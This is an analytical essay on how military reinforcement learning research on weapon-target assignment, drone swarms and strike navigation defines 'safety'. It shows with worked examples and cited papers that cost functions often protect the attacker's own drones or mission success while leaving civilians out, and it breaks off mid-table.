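# What safety means in military reinforcement learning research on targeting and swarms

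## How reinforcement learning represents safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that gives the highest total score. Programs trained this way play Go and StarCraft better than people do, and engineers also use RL to control robots. Military laboratories, universities and companies now use it to train software to plan attacks, assign weapons to targets and fly drones.

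Safe RL is a branch of reinforcement learning that adds a measure of harm and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward while keeping that harm within a limit. Its standard examples are civilian, such as a factory arm that must not hit the people beside it or a car that must not crash. When the machine is a weapon, the word "safe" means little unless the harm is specified, because the same training procedure can be used to limit bystander deaths or the loss of attacking drones.

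Three tasks recur in the military research: firepower allocation, swarm coordination and autonomous navigation. Firepower allocation, or weapon-target assignment, means deciding which weapons to use against which targets. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Weapon-Target Assignment to Support Military Decision-Making*, Lee, Eom and colleagues (2025) trained software to choose units, weapons and the number of rounds based on an enemy unit's type, distance and condition and its own side's remaining ammunition. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other without an operator steering each one. Closely related work, such as *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains several aircraft to fight together. Autonomous navigation means reaching a destination without a pilot, past obstacles and sometimes air defences. *Intent-Context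 Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) addresses the related problem of how an uncrewed aircraft makes its own decisions in combat.

### Policy, reward and simulation

Training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the system observes and returns an action. *AGAMOTTO*, by Corbett (2026) of the US Army Cyber Institute, describes a simple example, a prototype meant to one day help leaders of small infantry units plan an attack. A squad of about ten simulated soldiers starts in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in California, with an enemy squad of the same size somewhere in it. At each step, the software observes a state (here the coordinates of the squad and its objective), takes an action such as moving or shooting, and receives a reward. The simulator then works out the next state, and the cycle repeats.

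Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

A learner that begins with random moves has to fail often before it improves, so most training takes place in simulators, where each failure takes little time and money. Corbett ran the simulated village at 50 times normal speed. The simulator also limits what the software can learn. Corbett's prototype has no vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and its soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings. If a simulator has no civilians, it can't register a civilian death, so a policy trained in it won't learn to avoid one.

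Corbett writes that rewards are "defined arbitrarily", though in military uses they will probably reflect terrain, enemy deaths and friendly losses. For an attack meant to destroy the enemy squad, Corbett awards 5 points for wiping it out and deducts 5 for the loss of the whole friendly squad. Each enemy death adds 0.45 and each friendly death subtracts 0.50. Corbett lists much smaller amounts for movement and collisions, and none for civilians.

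The deduction for a friendly death is a penalty, a negative reward that gains elsewhere may outweigh. Under Corbett's figures, a squad that killed all ten enemies and lost nine of its own soldiers would earn 5 for the victory and 4.5 for the individual kills, lose 4.5 for its dead, and finish 5 points ahead. An officer might not accept that trade. The reward only approximates what the officer wants, often loosely. Corbett's first trained squad, for example, settled on a policy that earned a healthy average reward but never destroyed the enemy.

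### Reward subject to a limit on cost

Safe RL takes the unwanted events out of the reward and counts them separately. The usual form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work that Eitan Altman published in 1999. Leaving out the discount factor, it reads:

> maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]
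> subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost at each step, T is the last step, and d is the cost threshold. E is the expected value, in practice the average over many runs. The cost function sets c, so it determines which events count as unsafe and by how much. A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own threshold.

The constraint rules out any policy whose average cost exceeds the threshold d, however high its reward. The remaining policies are compared only on reward, so reducing cost further below d brings no credit. A safe policy in this sense is therefore the most rewarding one that stays within the limit, which may not be the least harmful one available.

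*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed this form as the standard for the field and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered space. By default, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The human designer sets the threshold.

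One detail of those environments bears directly on weapons. The easier constrained version of the goal task includes a vase, which represents a fragile object, but the designers left it out of the cost function. A robot that smashes the vase therefore has a perfect safety record, provided that it keeps out of the marked hazards. In the harder version, vases are just as visible, but hitting them incurs a cost.

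Almost anything can go into a cost function. Kushwaha and colleagues collect examples that include collisions, drug side effects, bankruptcy, wear on factory machines and the volume of radio traffic within a drone swarm, all of which fit the formula equally well.

### Three plans

Suppose that a piece of planning software can choose among three plans of attack. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Mission value | Own losses | Expected civilian deaths |
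|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0 |

With no constraint, the software selects plan A, which has the highest mission value. If the cost function counts own losses, with a threshold of 1, only plan B qualifies. Researchers could then truthfully report that their safety constraint cut own losses from three to one with a modest reduction in mission value. But plan B is also expected to kill one more civilian than plan A, and a results table that lists only mission value and own losses would not show this.

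If the cost function instead counts civilian deaths, with a threshold of 0, the software selects C. A different author might treat mission failure as the danger and require a mission value of at least 9. The software then selects A, the plan it would have chosen with no safety term.

The optimisation works the same way regardless of who or what the cost function protects. Whoever writes the function makes that choice, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one choice over another. There is also no mathematical way to settle conflicts between constraints. If own losses are capped at 1 and civilian deaths at 0, no plan in this example meets both limits. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies every constraint. When none does, someone has to loosen a threshold, which in this example means deciding whether to accept more dead soldiers or more dead civilians.

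### How a Lagrange multiplier prices the cost

A person choosing among three plans can cross out the ones that break the limit, but a drone policy has far too many possible forms for that. A common solution turns the limit into a penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. The software trains on r − λc, the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. The algorithm raises λ if the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average cost is below the threshold.

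Suppose the same three plans are subject to a cap of 1 on the average number of civilian deaths. With a penalty of 0.5 per death, A scores 10 − 2 = 8, B scores 5.5 and C scores 6. The software selects A, whose four deaths break the cap, so the penalty rises. With a penalty of 2, A scores 2, B scores −2 and C still scores 6. The software selects C, which is well under the cap, so the penalty falls. It balances at 1, where A and C both score 6.

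That final penalty weight measures how much reward the policy gives up at the margin to meet the limit, here one point of mission value for each expected death avoided. A final weight of zero generally means that the best policy would have met the limit anyway. For example, the weight is zero when the mission value must be at least 9, because A already satisfies that requirement.

At any single moment of training, a multiplier works the same way as the penalty in Corbett's infantry prototype, but the designer fixes a different quantity beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In constrained RL, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate instead,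 and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues at length against fixed penalties, partly through a mathematical example. The problem is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. A penalty coefficient below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit. A coefficient above 1 drives sin x to zero, which is lower than the limit requires, and no coefficient gives a solution exactly at the limit. The same thing happens with the three plans, where any fixed penalty below 1 per civilian death results in four deaths and any penalty above 1 results in none.

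Ramirez and colleagues also argue that thresholds make researchers easier to hold accountable, which matters more for anyone reading weapons research. A reader can check whether a policy stays under a threshold, and raising the threshold visibly relaxes the requirement. A penalty weight gives the reader no such limit to check. Lowering it also relaxes the requirement, but the change "can pass for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of training settings. They do not object to penalties for mere preferences, and they concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

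Enforcing a limit can sharply reduce reward. Ray and colleagues compared a standard algorithm with a version that adds a Lagrange multiplier. Averaged over 18 environments, the multiplier cut violation of the limit to under 3 per cent of the standard algorithm's level and reward to 24 per cent. An engineer who wants performance therefore has a reason to define the cost function narrowly or set the threshold high, whether the system is a warehouse robot or a weapon.

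### An average limit and a rule for every step

With a penalty of 1 per expected civilian death, plans A and C score the same. The best policy under the cap carries out A in one run out of four and C in the other three, so expected civilian deaths average exactly 1 and mission value averages 7. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random between courses of action to meet its constraints exactly.

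The constraint limits only the average over runs, so the mixture counts as safe even though a quarter of its runs have four expected civilian deaths each. A cap of 1 expected civilian death in every run would rule out A entirely and leave C.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common kinds of constraint. The limit on expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so the multiplier method applies directly. Other constraints limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during a run. The strictest require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step, with probability 1.

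A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per run can also limit the probability that a run contains any unsafe step, because that probability can never exceed the average. If the average is 0.05, at most one run in twenty contains an unsafe step. A limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing about this probability.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this connection to build a cost function for humanoid and flying robots. For a run of T + 1 steps and a tolerated probability δ of any unsafe step, the cost is 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for each safe step. The total over a full run is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, and so the chance of any unsafe step, at or below δ. Discounting loosens this guarantee slightly. The converse does not hold,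 because a policy that rarely enters danger but stays there when it does can satisfy the limit on probability and still exceed the limit on the total.

Rules that apply at every step suit harms that safe behavior at other steps can't make up for. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot joint that a single excessive force would ruin and a drone that must stay within a range of altitudes. Such rules are hard to learn by trial and error, so engineers often use a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule.

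Ranking papers by the strictness of their constraints makes sense only when the constraints address the same harm. For example, a constraint guaranteed to hold at every step may limit only a drone's altitude, while a looser limit on the average number of civilian deaths at least addresses harm to civilians.

### Whom a safety term can protect

The protected party is whoever or whatever a safety term is meant to keep from harm. The main candidates in military papers are the attacker's own platforms, civilians, and the success of the mission. Each has a precedent in civilian safe RL.

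Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several competing definitions of safety and conclude that a real application has to consider the agent, its environment and the people around it. They especially emphasize preventing an adversary from destroying or taking over the agent. Protecting a delivery robot largely protects the people around it too, since a collision is bad for both the robot and the pedestrian. In an attack, however, protecting the drone can endanger people near its target, as in plan B.

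Some researchers treat mission success as part of safety, although it seems to belong in the reward. They define safety as keeping the reward above a minimum, or as never letting it fall during training. Ray and colleagues reject both definitions for confusing doing the task well with doing it safely. Their objection has some force for a weapon, because doing its task well may mean killing people.

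Those authors also answer a more general criticism of constrained RL. Critics point out that a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe system, so the method merely moves the difficulty from the reward to the cost. Part of their answer is that a good cost function should be reusable. For example, one that encodes "do not physically strike a human" remains relevant whatever the robot is building. This is a reasonable hope for civilian machines, but it fails for a system whose task may be to strike a human, because the designer must then specify which humans the cost covers. A cost function from a factory or a warehouse does not make that distinction.

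Translation adds a further ambiguity, because much of the relevant research comes from China and Chinese technical writing uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The standard terms for functional safety and for information security both end in *anquan*, as Zhao (2026) points out in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"). As a rough guide, Zhao borrows Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's distinction between safety, which concerns harm the system might do to its surroundings, and security, which concerns harm that something in the surroundings might do to the system. Safety in this sense deals with faults, design errors and foreseeable misuse, while security assumes an opponent. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security, but accepts that existing laws and standards will keep their names.

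Under that distinction, a drone that avoids hitting a bystander is safe, and a drone that avoids enemy fire is secure. A Chinese author can describe either as *anquan*, and a translator will often write "safe" for both. When an English abstract describes safe flight through defended airspace, "safe" may therefore refer only to the drone's own survival, and the reader has to check the cost function to find out.

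## Firepower allocation: what the objective counts and leaves out

Mathematicians were working on weapon-target assignment decades before anyone applied RL to it, and many newer papers inherit their objective. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* gives the usual form: assign the available weapons so that the total expected value of the surviving targets is as small as possible. In symbols:

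> minimise V₁s₁ + V₂s₂ + … + V_m s_m

Here m is the number of targets, V is the value of a target, and s is the probability that the target survives everything the attacker fires at it. "Survival" in this literature therefore refers to the enemy's targets. The inputs are the value of each target, the number of weapons, and the probability that each weapon destroys each target.

Suppose that an attacker has two weapons and two targets, worth 10 and 4, and that any shot has an even chance of destroying its target. One shot at each target leaves an expected surviving value of 5 + 2 = 7. Two shots at the first leave 2.5 + 4 = 6.5, so software that minimizes surviving value fires both at the first target. It would do the same if a block of flats stood next to that target, because the flats would not change any of the inputs.

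An officer who knew about the flats could lower the value of the target beside them. If the value were 6 instead of 10, the software would fire one shot at each target, including the one beside the flats. It would leave that target alone only if the value were below 2. Lowering the value therefore works like a fixed penalty, but someone reading the list of values later could not tell whether a target scored 2 because it was militarily unimportant or because people lived beside it. Removing the target from the list would protect the flats, but the officer, not the objective, would be providing that protection.

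### Destroyed value at high speed

Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023) kept this objective almost unchanged in an early RL version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*. They trained a policy to assign up to 20 hypersonic weapons to up to 12 targets. The reward is the total value of the targets destroyed, multiplied by a constant.

Their main result is that the trained policy works out an assignment in about 1.5 milliseconds, while a conventional optimiser takes about two seconds on average. They round this to a 1,000-fold speed-up. The policy's median score was 92 per cent of the optimiser's, while a simple rule of thumb reached 62 per cent.

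The speed matters because the weapons can identify their targets only in the last 8 to 16 seconds of flight. Gaudet and colleagues want the weapons to divide the targets among themselves in that time, without a prior plan. A person could hardly review the assignment that quickly, so nobody is likely to correct for what the reward omits.

One time in ten, the simulated sensor misidentifies a target, reporting it as one class more or less valuable than it is. But every object in the simulation is a target worth at least 1, so the simulation leaves out errors such as mistaking a civilian lorry for a missile launcher.

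The reward also assigns no value to the attacker's own vehicles. Defences intercept about 63 per cent of them in the main scenario, and each loss counts only as a lost chance to destroy a target. This is reasonable because the vehicles that get through destroy themselves on arrival.

Later work has continued to compete on performance. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) introduces ARFA, an attention-based reinforcement learning framework for assignment, and reports that it outperforms selected exact and heuristic algorithms. Heuristic algorithms look for a good answer quickly but don't guarantee the best one. An exact algorithm that runs to the end finds the best possible score, so a learned model can beat it only in speed, in the size of problem it can handle, or when the exact method has to stop early, and none of these advantages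 would add a missing harm to the objective.

### Own losses in a tank battle

Nam Eung H. and Hyung Jun K. (2024), in *Static Weapon-Target Assignment Based on Battle Probabilities and Time-Discounted Reward*, come close to giving first priority to protecting an army's own vehicles. The two work for the South Korean company Hanwha Systems and published the paper in India's *Defence Science Journal*. Their method pairs friendly tanks with enemy tanks one at a time, always taking the pairing with the highest reward, and doesn't use RL. They tested it with tank data from the online game World of Tanks.

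For each possible pairing, they calculate the probability of four outcomes: both tanks survive, only the friendly one does, only the enemy one does, or neither does. These probabilities provide all the information needed to count friendly losses, but the stated objective is to minimise the enemy's total value, where each enemy tank's value is its attack power multiplied by its health.

Two of their test cases show that the score leaves out the risk to the friendly tank. In both, one friendly tank faces a light tank and a far more powerful tank destroyer, and the algorithm sends it against the light tank. The friendly tank has about an 8 per cent chance of being destroyed when the two enemies are too far apart to help each other, and about a 29 per cent chance when they are close together. The enemy's total value falls from 656,600 to about 652,423 in both cases, so the score is the same.

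The designer could account for that risk by subtracting the expected loss from the score, much as Corbett does for dead soldiers, or by capping the risk. A 10 per cent cap on the chance of losing the tank would allow the first engagement and rule out the second.

But a threshold would conflict with the model's rule that every friendly tank must attack exactly one enemy. In the second case, attacking the tank destroyer carries the same 29 per cent risk as attacking the light tank, so the only way to stay within the threshold is to attack neither, which the rule forbids. Gaudet and colleagues impose the same rule on their hypersonic weapons. Even where the rules let a weapon go unused, the standard objective gives no reason to hold it back, since another shot can only lower the expected value of the surviving targets.

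Nam and Hyung begin by observing that armies are replacing soldiers with uncrewed vehicles to reduce troop losses. These soldiers are safer because they are away from the fighting, whatever the assignment algorithm does. Counting vehicle losses in the objective would protect equipment but not civilians, and it could make things worse for civilians, as plan B did in the earlier three-plan example.

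### Defence and the value of a zone

The case for calling these objectives protective is much stronger when the weapons are defensive. *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* traces the problem in operations research to a 1958 paper by Manne, and describes the task as assigning interceptors to incoming missiles to minimize the chance that a missile destroys a protected asset. Much of the literature still addresses the defender's problem. If people live or work at the protected asset, a better assignment protects them too.

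Some defensive models count the assets only indirectly. In *Optimization of Multi-Platform Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) minimise the expected threat value of the incoming targets while using few resources. A town under attack counts in such an objective only to the extent that the threat values reflect it.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) includes the assets directly. Autenrieb and Ostermann, from the German Aerospace Center, used GPT-4o mini, a large language model, for the assignment task instead of training a policy by RL. Their prompt gives each defended asset a priority (0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 in the printed example) and instructs the model to protect the high-priority ones. In their one simulated scenario, ten interceptors faced ten attackers heading for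 three sites "such as air bases or command sites". The interceptors stopped every attacker, and conventional algorithms did about equally well.

The authors consider it an advantage that nobody has to choose numerical weights for distance, speed and threat in advance. But someone still has to choose the asset priorities, and without the weights, a reviewer has no written figures showing how the model trades these factors against one another.

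*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) has an objective closer to protecting people on the ground. In the simulation, 50 explosive drones fly towards an area with three circular zones, and the policy chooses which drone each of four weapons should try to shoot down. When a drone hits a zone, the policy receives a penalty equal to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. There is no other reward, so destroying a drone improves the score only if it prevents damage to a zone.

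Over 500 simulated attacks, damage under the trained policy averaged 40.70 per cent of the maximum possible, about 22 per cent less than the 52.14 per cent under a hand-written rule. If there are people in the zones, this is the only trained policy described so far whose reward would tend to keep civilians alive.

How far it does so depends on the zone values, which are 2, 5 and 10. Palmas cites infrastructure, military installations and civilian targets as reasons for the research but gives no basis for these numbers, and the simulated zones have no inhabitants. Suppose explosive power runs from 1 to 3, as in Palmas's hand-written rule. The penalty is then 10 points if the weakest drone hits the most valuable zone, and 6 if the strongest drone hits the least valuable one. If the most valuable zone is a radar station and the least valuable is a housing estate, the policy will let the strongest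 drone hit the estate in order to stop the weakest from hitting the radar station. Basing the zone values on population would reverse that priority without changing the formula.

Palmas reports that the policy learned to use "sacrificial zones" to shield more valuable ones. Defenders with too few interceptors have long had to choose what to protect, and giving up a warehouse to save a power station may be sensible. But when the zones are residential, the people who set their values are deciding in advance whose homes to leave undefended.

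The reward also has no term for anything outside the zones. The simulation spreads the drones' impact points evenly across the target area, so some drones land between zones without any penalty. When a weapon hits a drone, the simulation removes the drone and its explosives and models no falling debris. A missed shot affects the reward only if the drone goes on to strike a zone, and the simulation doesn't model where the stray round lands. The reward therefore gives a policy no incentive to shoot a drone down over a field rather than over a street.

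Palmas writes that the results highlight the "safety" of using such tools to support decisions. The paper compares the policies on damage to the zones, time spent tracking drones and use of the available weapons. Only the first measures harm, and only harm to the zones. But Palmas intends the software to advise human operators, who could approve or change its choices, so an operator who knew what lay beneath a drone could still take that into account.

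### The commander's desired effect

Two South Korean studies, by researchers at Soongsil University and the company Konan Technology, depart from the standard objective in another way. Their software is designed to inflict the amount of damage a commander has ordered, rather than to destroy as much value as possible.

The reward in Lee and colleagues' 2025 study has four parts. The policy earns reward for damaging the enemy unit and loses it for the cost of ammunition, for exceeding the ordered level of damage, and for falling short of that level. An attack counts as successful only if the enemy's remaining strength is within a set margin of the commander's figure, so an attack can fail by doing too much damage or too little.

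The abstract reports two improvements over heuristic methods. The 27.17 per cent rise in achieving the desired effect (27.12 in the body of the paper) is a difference in percentage points. The two RL policies succeeded in 91.5 per cent of attacks on average, and the two heuristics in 64.4 per cent. The 38.61 per cent rise in ammunition efficiency is a relative gain, in a measure that divides the success rate by the cost of the ammunition used in successful attacks. Ammunition cost fell by about 12 per cent.

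The objective penalizes damage to the enemy unit beyond what the commander wanted. Firing fewer rounds to avoid this penalty may well hurt fewer bystanders, but the model measures damage only to the enemy unit. It also leaves out friendly losses. Lee and colleagues write that weapon-target assignment directly affects the survival of friendly forces, but the enemy units in their simulation move without firing back.

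The follow-up paper, *AI Fire Support Officer* (Lee, Eom and colleagues, 2026), reports an average improvement of 29 per cent in mission achievement while "effectively satisfying given operational constraints". The abstract compares the system with earlier RL and heuristic methods together, but the figure matches only the comparison with the heuristics. The new policy succeeded in 90.5 per cent of test cases, 29 percentage points more than the two heuristics' average of 61.5 per cent. It beat the average of all seven alternatives by about 16 points. The best of the other RL methods reached 86.7 per cent.

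The three constraints all concern the choice of munition:

- Certain munitions are off limits for certain targets. The policy complied 100 per cent of the time.
- For certain targets, one type of munition takes priority. The policy complied 98.4 per cent of the time.
- Each friendly unit can use only certain munitions. The policy complied 97.9 per cent of the time.

None of these rules mentions friendly losses or civilians. The authors say the first rule is useful because it prevents wasted resources. They penalize each violation by one point rather than limiting how often the policy may break the rules.

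The paper calls for "safer" learning because a bad decision made by trial and error could be very dangerous in a military setting. It has the policy imitate recorded decisions that earned a high reward, which makes training more stable. The same reward determines which decisions are worth imitating, so a recorded attack that would have killed bystanders could still qualify as a good example.

The same study's damage formula includes each munition's lethal radius, the distance within which it kills, but the software applies that radius only to the enemy unit and leaves out any bystanders within it. A camera-based detector supplies the type and position of each object it detects, which the system treats as information about targets and friendly units. The detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, was 99.99 per cent on images like those it had trained on and 86.68 per cent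 on images from equipment in real use. Even if the detector picked up a person or building that belonged to neither side, the policy's description of the battlefield has no entry for it.

### Running out of ammunition and harming someone

Papers on firepower allocation use the word "constraint" for almost any restriction. Autenrieb and Ostermann give launcher capacity, range, timing and the compatibility of interceptors with targets as examples. Their prompt to the language model also includes, under the heading "constraints", an instruction to return the answer as a row of numbers. A reader used to safe RL, where a constraint usually limits some harm, could easily misread a claim that a weapon system satisfies all its constraints.

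One way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the software ignores the limit.

| Limit | Study | Result of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds left in stock | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | The simulator cuts the order to the rounds available |
| Maximum range of a unit | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | The shots do no damage |
| Munitions a unit can use | Lee and colleagues, 2026 | The policy loses a point |
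| Time a weapon needs to recharge | Palmas | The weapon can't fire yet |
| One target for each interceptor | Autenrieb and Ostermann | The program asks again or falls back on a conventional algorithm |

Every row lists a consequence for the mission: the order is impossible, it wastes ammunition, or the software has to try again. A safety constraint is needed when the weapon is loaded, the target is in range and the attack would work, but would also harm someone the designer wants to protect.

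The rule against using certain munitions on certain targets is harder to classify, because an army might bar a munition for being ineffective against armour or for spreading fragments across a neighbourhood. In the 2026 study, Lee and colleagues express the rule as a list of forbidden combinations of situation and action, which would suit either reason. To prevent harm to people near the target, the software would need data on who is there, which its current inputs do not include.

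A rule against shelling near a hospital would also need stricter enforcement than the rule about which munitions each unit can use, which the policy broke roughly one time in fifty. That rate is an inconvenience when the error is a mismatch between a unit and its ammunition, but it would be alarming for shelling near a hospital. Palmas uses a stricter method, removing drones that are already out of action from the policy's options so that it can't waste shots on them. A designer could remove a hospital from a list of possible targets in the same way. The policy could then never select the hospital, but could still hit it by firing at something next door.

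## Strike missions in which the hazard is enemy radar

Once firepower allocation has given a weapon a target, the weapon or the aircraft carrying it still has to get there. Some researchers use safe RL in its formal sense for that part of an attack. An early and explicit example is *Research on reinforcement learning-based safe decision-making methodology for multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023), by Yue, Yang and colleagues at China's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, who trained three simulated drones to strike a defended target.

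Unlike the firepower papers, this one sets up a proper CMDP, so its definition of "safe" is explicit. It appeared in a journal collection on the safety and security of robotic systems, and its introduction begins with civilian uses of drones such as disaster management and power-line inspection.

### The mission and its cost function

The opponent has one surface-to-air missile battery, one target and three radar sites, all at positions the attackers already know from satellite images. One drone acts as a decoy, another locates and identifies the target, and a third fires the missile. The mission succeeds if all three complete their tasks. Each drone has its own CMDP:

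| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| State | The drone's position, speed and heading, and its distance from the target |
| Actions | Turning and changing speed |
| Reward | 10 points for completing its task, points for getting closer to the missile battery, and a deduction of 0.1 for each time step |
| Cost | 1 for each time step within range of a hazard, otherwise 0 |
| Cost threshold | 3 |

In the Safety Gym environments of Ray and colleagues, a hazard is a circle on the floor that a robot should keep out of. Yue and colleagues cite that work and use the same kind of cost, but their circle is the area that an enemy radar covers. A radar site can't damage a drone by itself. The danger comes from what the defenders do once they have detected the drone, so the cost function measures how long the drones spend where the enemy could detect them. Under the distinction that Zhao borrows from Bloomfield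 and Rushby, this is a matter of security rather than safety.

Nothing in the table represents civilians. The paper mentions an airport as an example of what the missile battery might protect, and an airport could well have passengers and staff in it. In the simulation, the target is a mark on a map that turns black when the missile hits. The second drone is supposed to identify the target accurately, but it earns its bonus by coming within a set distance of it, so misidentification cannot occur in the simulation.

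The state leaves out the radar sites too. A drone can still learn to avoid them, at least if they stay in the same place, because it is penalized whenever it enters their range. Leaving civilians out of the state would therefore not by itself prevent a policy from learning to spare them, if the simulation included them and penalized harm to them.

The radar constraint could even increase the danger to civilians. Radar warns defenders of an attack, so the better the drones satisfy the constraint, the less time anyone near the target has to take cover.

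### Why the drones should survive

Yue and colleagues argue in their introduction that safety matters because standard RL maximises reward without regard to unsafe behaviour, and in a formation "losing one UAV may lead to mission failure" (a UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone). The drones have no crew, so the reason for protecting each one is that the others need it to complete the attack.

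The reward is based on the same reasoning. The detection drone receives its 10 points only if the decoy is in position, and the strike drone receives its own only if both of the others have done their part. Both bonuses depend on the decoy, so keeping it in the air is a step towards hitting the target.

A drone that the enemy shoots down on the way to its target has failed at its task, so an ordinary reward for completing the mission would reflect the loss if the simulator could represent it. In the usual civilian case, the harm is separate from the task. A delivery robot that injures a pedestrian may still deliver its parcel on time, so a reward for deliveries doesn't reflect the injury, and the designer needs a cost function to count it.

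In this simulator, nobody fires at the drone, and its next state depends only on equations for its own motion. It can fly straight through radar coverage and still collect its full bonus. The cost function therefore penalizes exposure that would be dangerous in a real attack.

The authors plan to move to a more realistic simulator in which the two sides contest each other more strongly. If the simulated enemy could shoot drones down, the ordinary reward would teach them some caution, as far as caution helped the mission. A separate limit on exposure would then matter mainly to a commander who wanted the drones back for some other reason, such as their price. The paper gives no such reason, and its reward includes nothing for returning home. By its stated reasoning, the strike drone no longer needs protection once its missile has hit the target.

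The cost function also leaves out some of the mission's dangers. The decoy earns its bonus within the missile battery's detection range, and the strike drone earns its bonus within the battery's launch range. If time spent there counted towards the cost, the strike drone could hardly finish its task without exceeding a threshold of three time steps. The strike drone can therefore count as safe while flying towards a battery that can shoot it down, as long as it has mostly avoided the three radar sites.

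### Average exposure over 50 runs

Yue and colleagues compared five algorithms on 50 randomly arranged layouts. Two, PPO and SAC, are standard RL algorithms that maximize only reward. The other three are also designed to keep the cost below the threshold. One of these, SAC-Lagrangian, adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC and comes from a 2020 paper on robots learning to walk. Yue and colleagues' own version, TSSAC, steadies the multiplier and saves training time by starting each drone from what the previous one learned.

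| Algorithm | Limits cost? | Successful missions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 92% | 3.8 |
| SAC | No | 98% | 5.0 |
| CPO | Yes | 76% | 3.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Yes | 96% | 3.0 |
| TSSAC | Yes | 96% | 3.0 |

SAC had the highest success rate and the highest cost. Two of the constrained methods, TSSAC and SAC-Lagrangian, succeeded in 96 per cent of runs. That is one mission in 50 fewer than SAC, too small a difference to show that the constraint reduced success. The third, CPO, succeeded in 76 per cent, which the paper attributes to inefficient learning. TSSAC and SAC-Lagrangian also had the same cost, so TSSAC's advantage in this test was faster training.

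A time step in the simulation lasts a tenth of a second. If the reported costs are plain counts of time steps, the threshold permits an average of 0.3 seconds of radar exposure per run, and the constrained methods reduced exposure from 0.5 seconds to 0.3. (The paper's formula also discounts later costs by 1 per cent per step, so exposure ten seconds into a flight counts for only about 37 per cent as much as exposure at the start.) The paper lists the threshold among its simulation settings but doesn't relate it to the chance of losing a drone, so a reader can't tell whether meeting the limit would prevent the loss of a drone.

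The introduction says that a drone should "never" do anything unsafe while exploring, such as flying into a hazardous area. The constraint is much weaker, because it limits an average that may be above zero. The drone paper cites *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021, Delft University of Technology) for its definition of a CMDP, and *WCSAC* points out that a threshold above 1 allows several unsafe interactions.

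As with the earlier mixture of plans A and C, a policy can meet a limit on average cost even though some of its runs exceed that limit. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a policy has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit of 1.95, but 81 per cent of its runs have a cost of 2.

An average can also hide rare but severe violations, as *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) illustrates. For the strike drones, 49 runs with no exposure and one run with 150 exposed steps would average exactly 3.0 exposed steps per run. That one run would give the enemy 15 seconds to detect and respond to a drone, yet the average would be the same if all 50 runs had 0.3 seconds of exposure each.

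Some test runs almost certainly went over the threshold, because the reported average of 3.0 would otherwise require nearly every run to have exactly three exposed steps. The drone paper nevertheless concludes that TSSAC "can guarantee safety during testing".

Yang and colleagues set a stricter limit, on the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. In the example with one bad run, the worst five of the 50 runs average 30 exposed steps, so a limit of 3 on that average would rule the policy out. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets a stricter limit, one for each action, based on the remaining cost allowance and time. Either method would protect the drones in the strike mission more reliably but would not protect anyone on the ground, because the cost would still count only radar exposure.

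### Four penalties for entering radar range

A separate experiment in the same paper compares the constraint with a fixed penalty. The researchers trained SAC with four different deductions for entering a hazard:

| Penalty | Behaviour of the drone |
|---|---|
| 0 | Flies straight through the first hazard |
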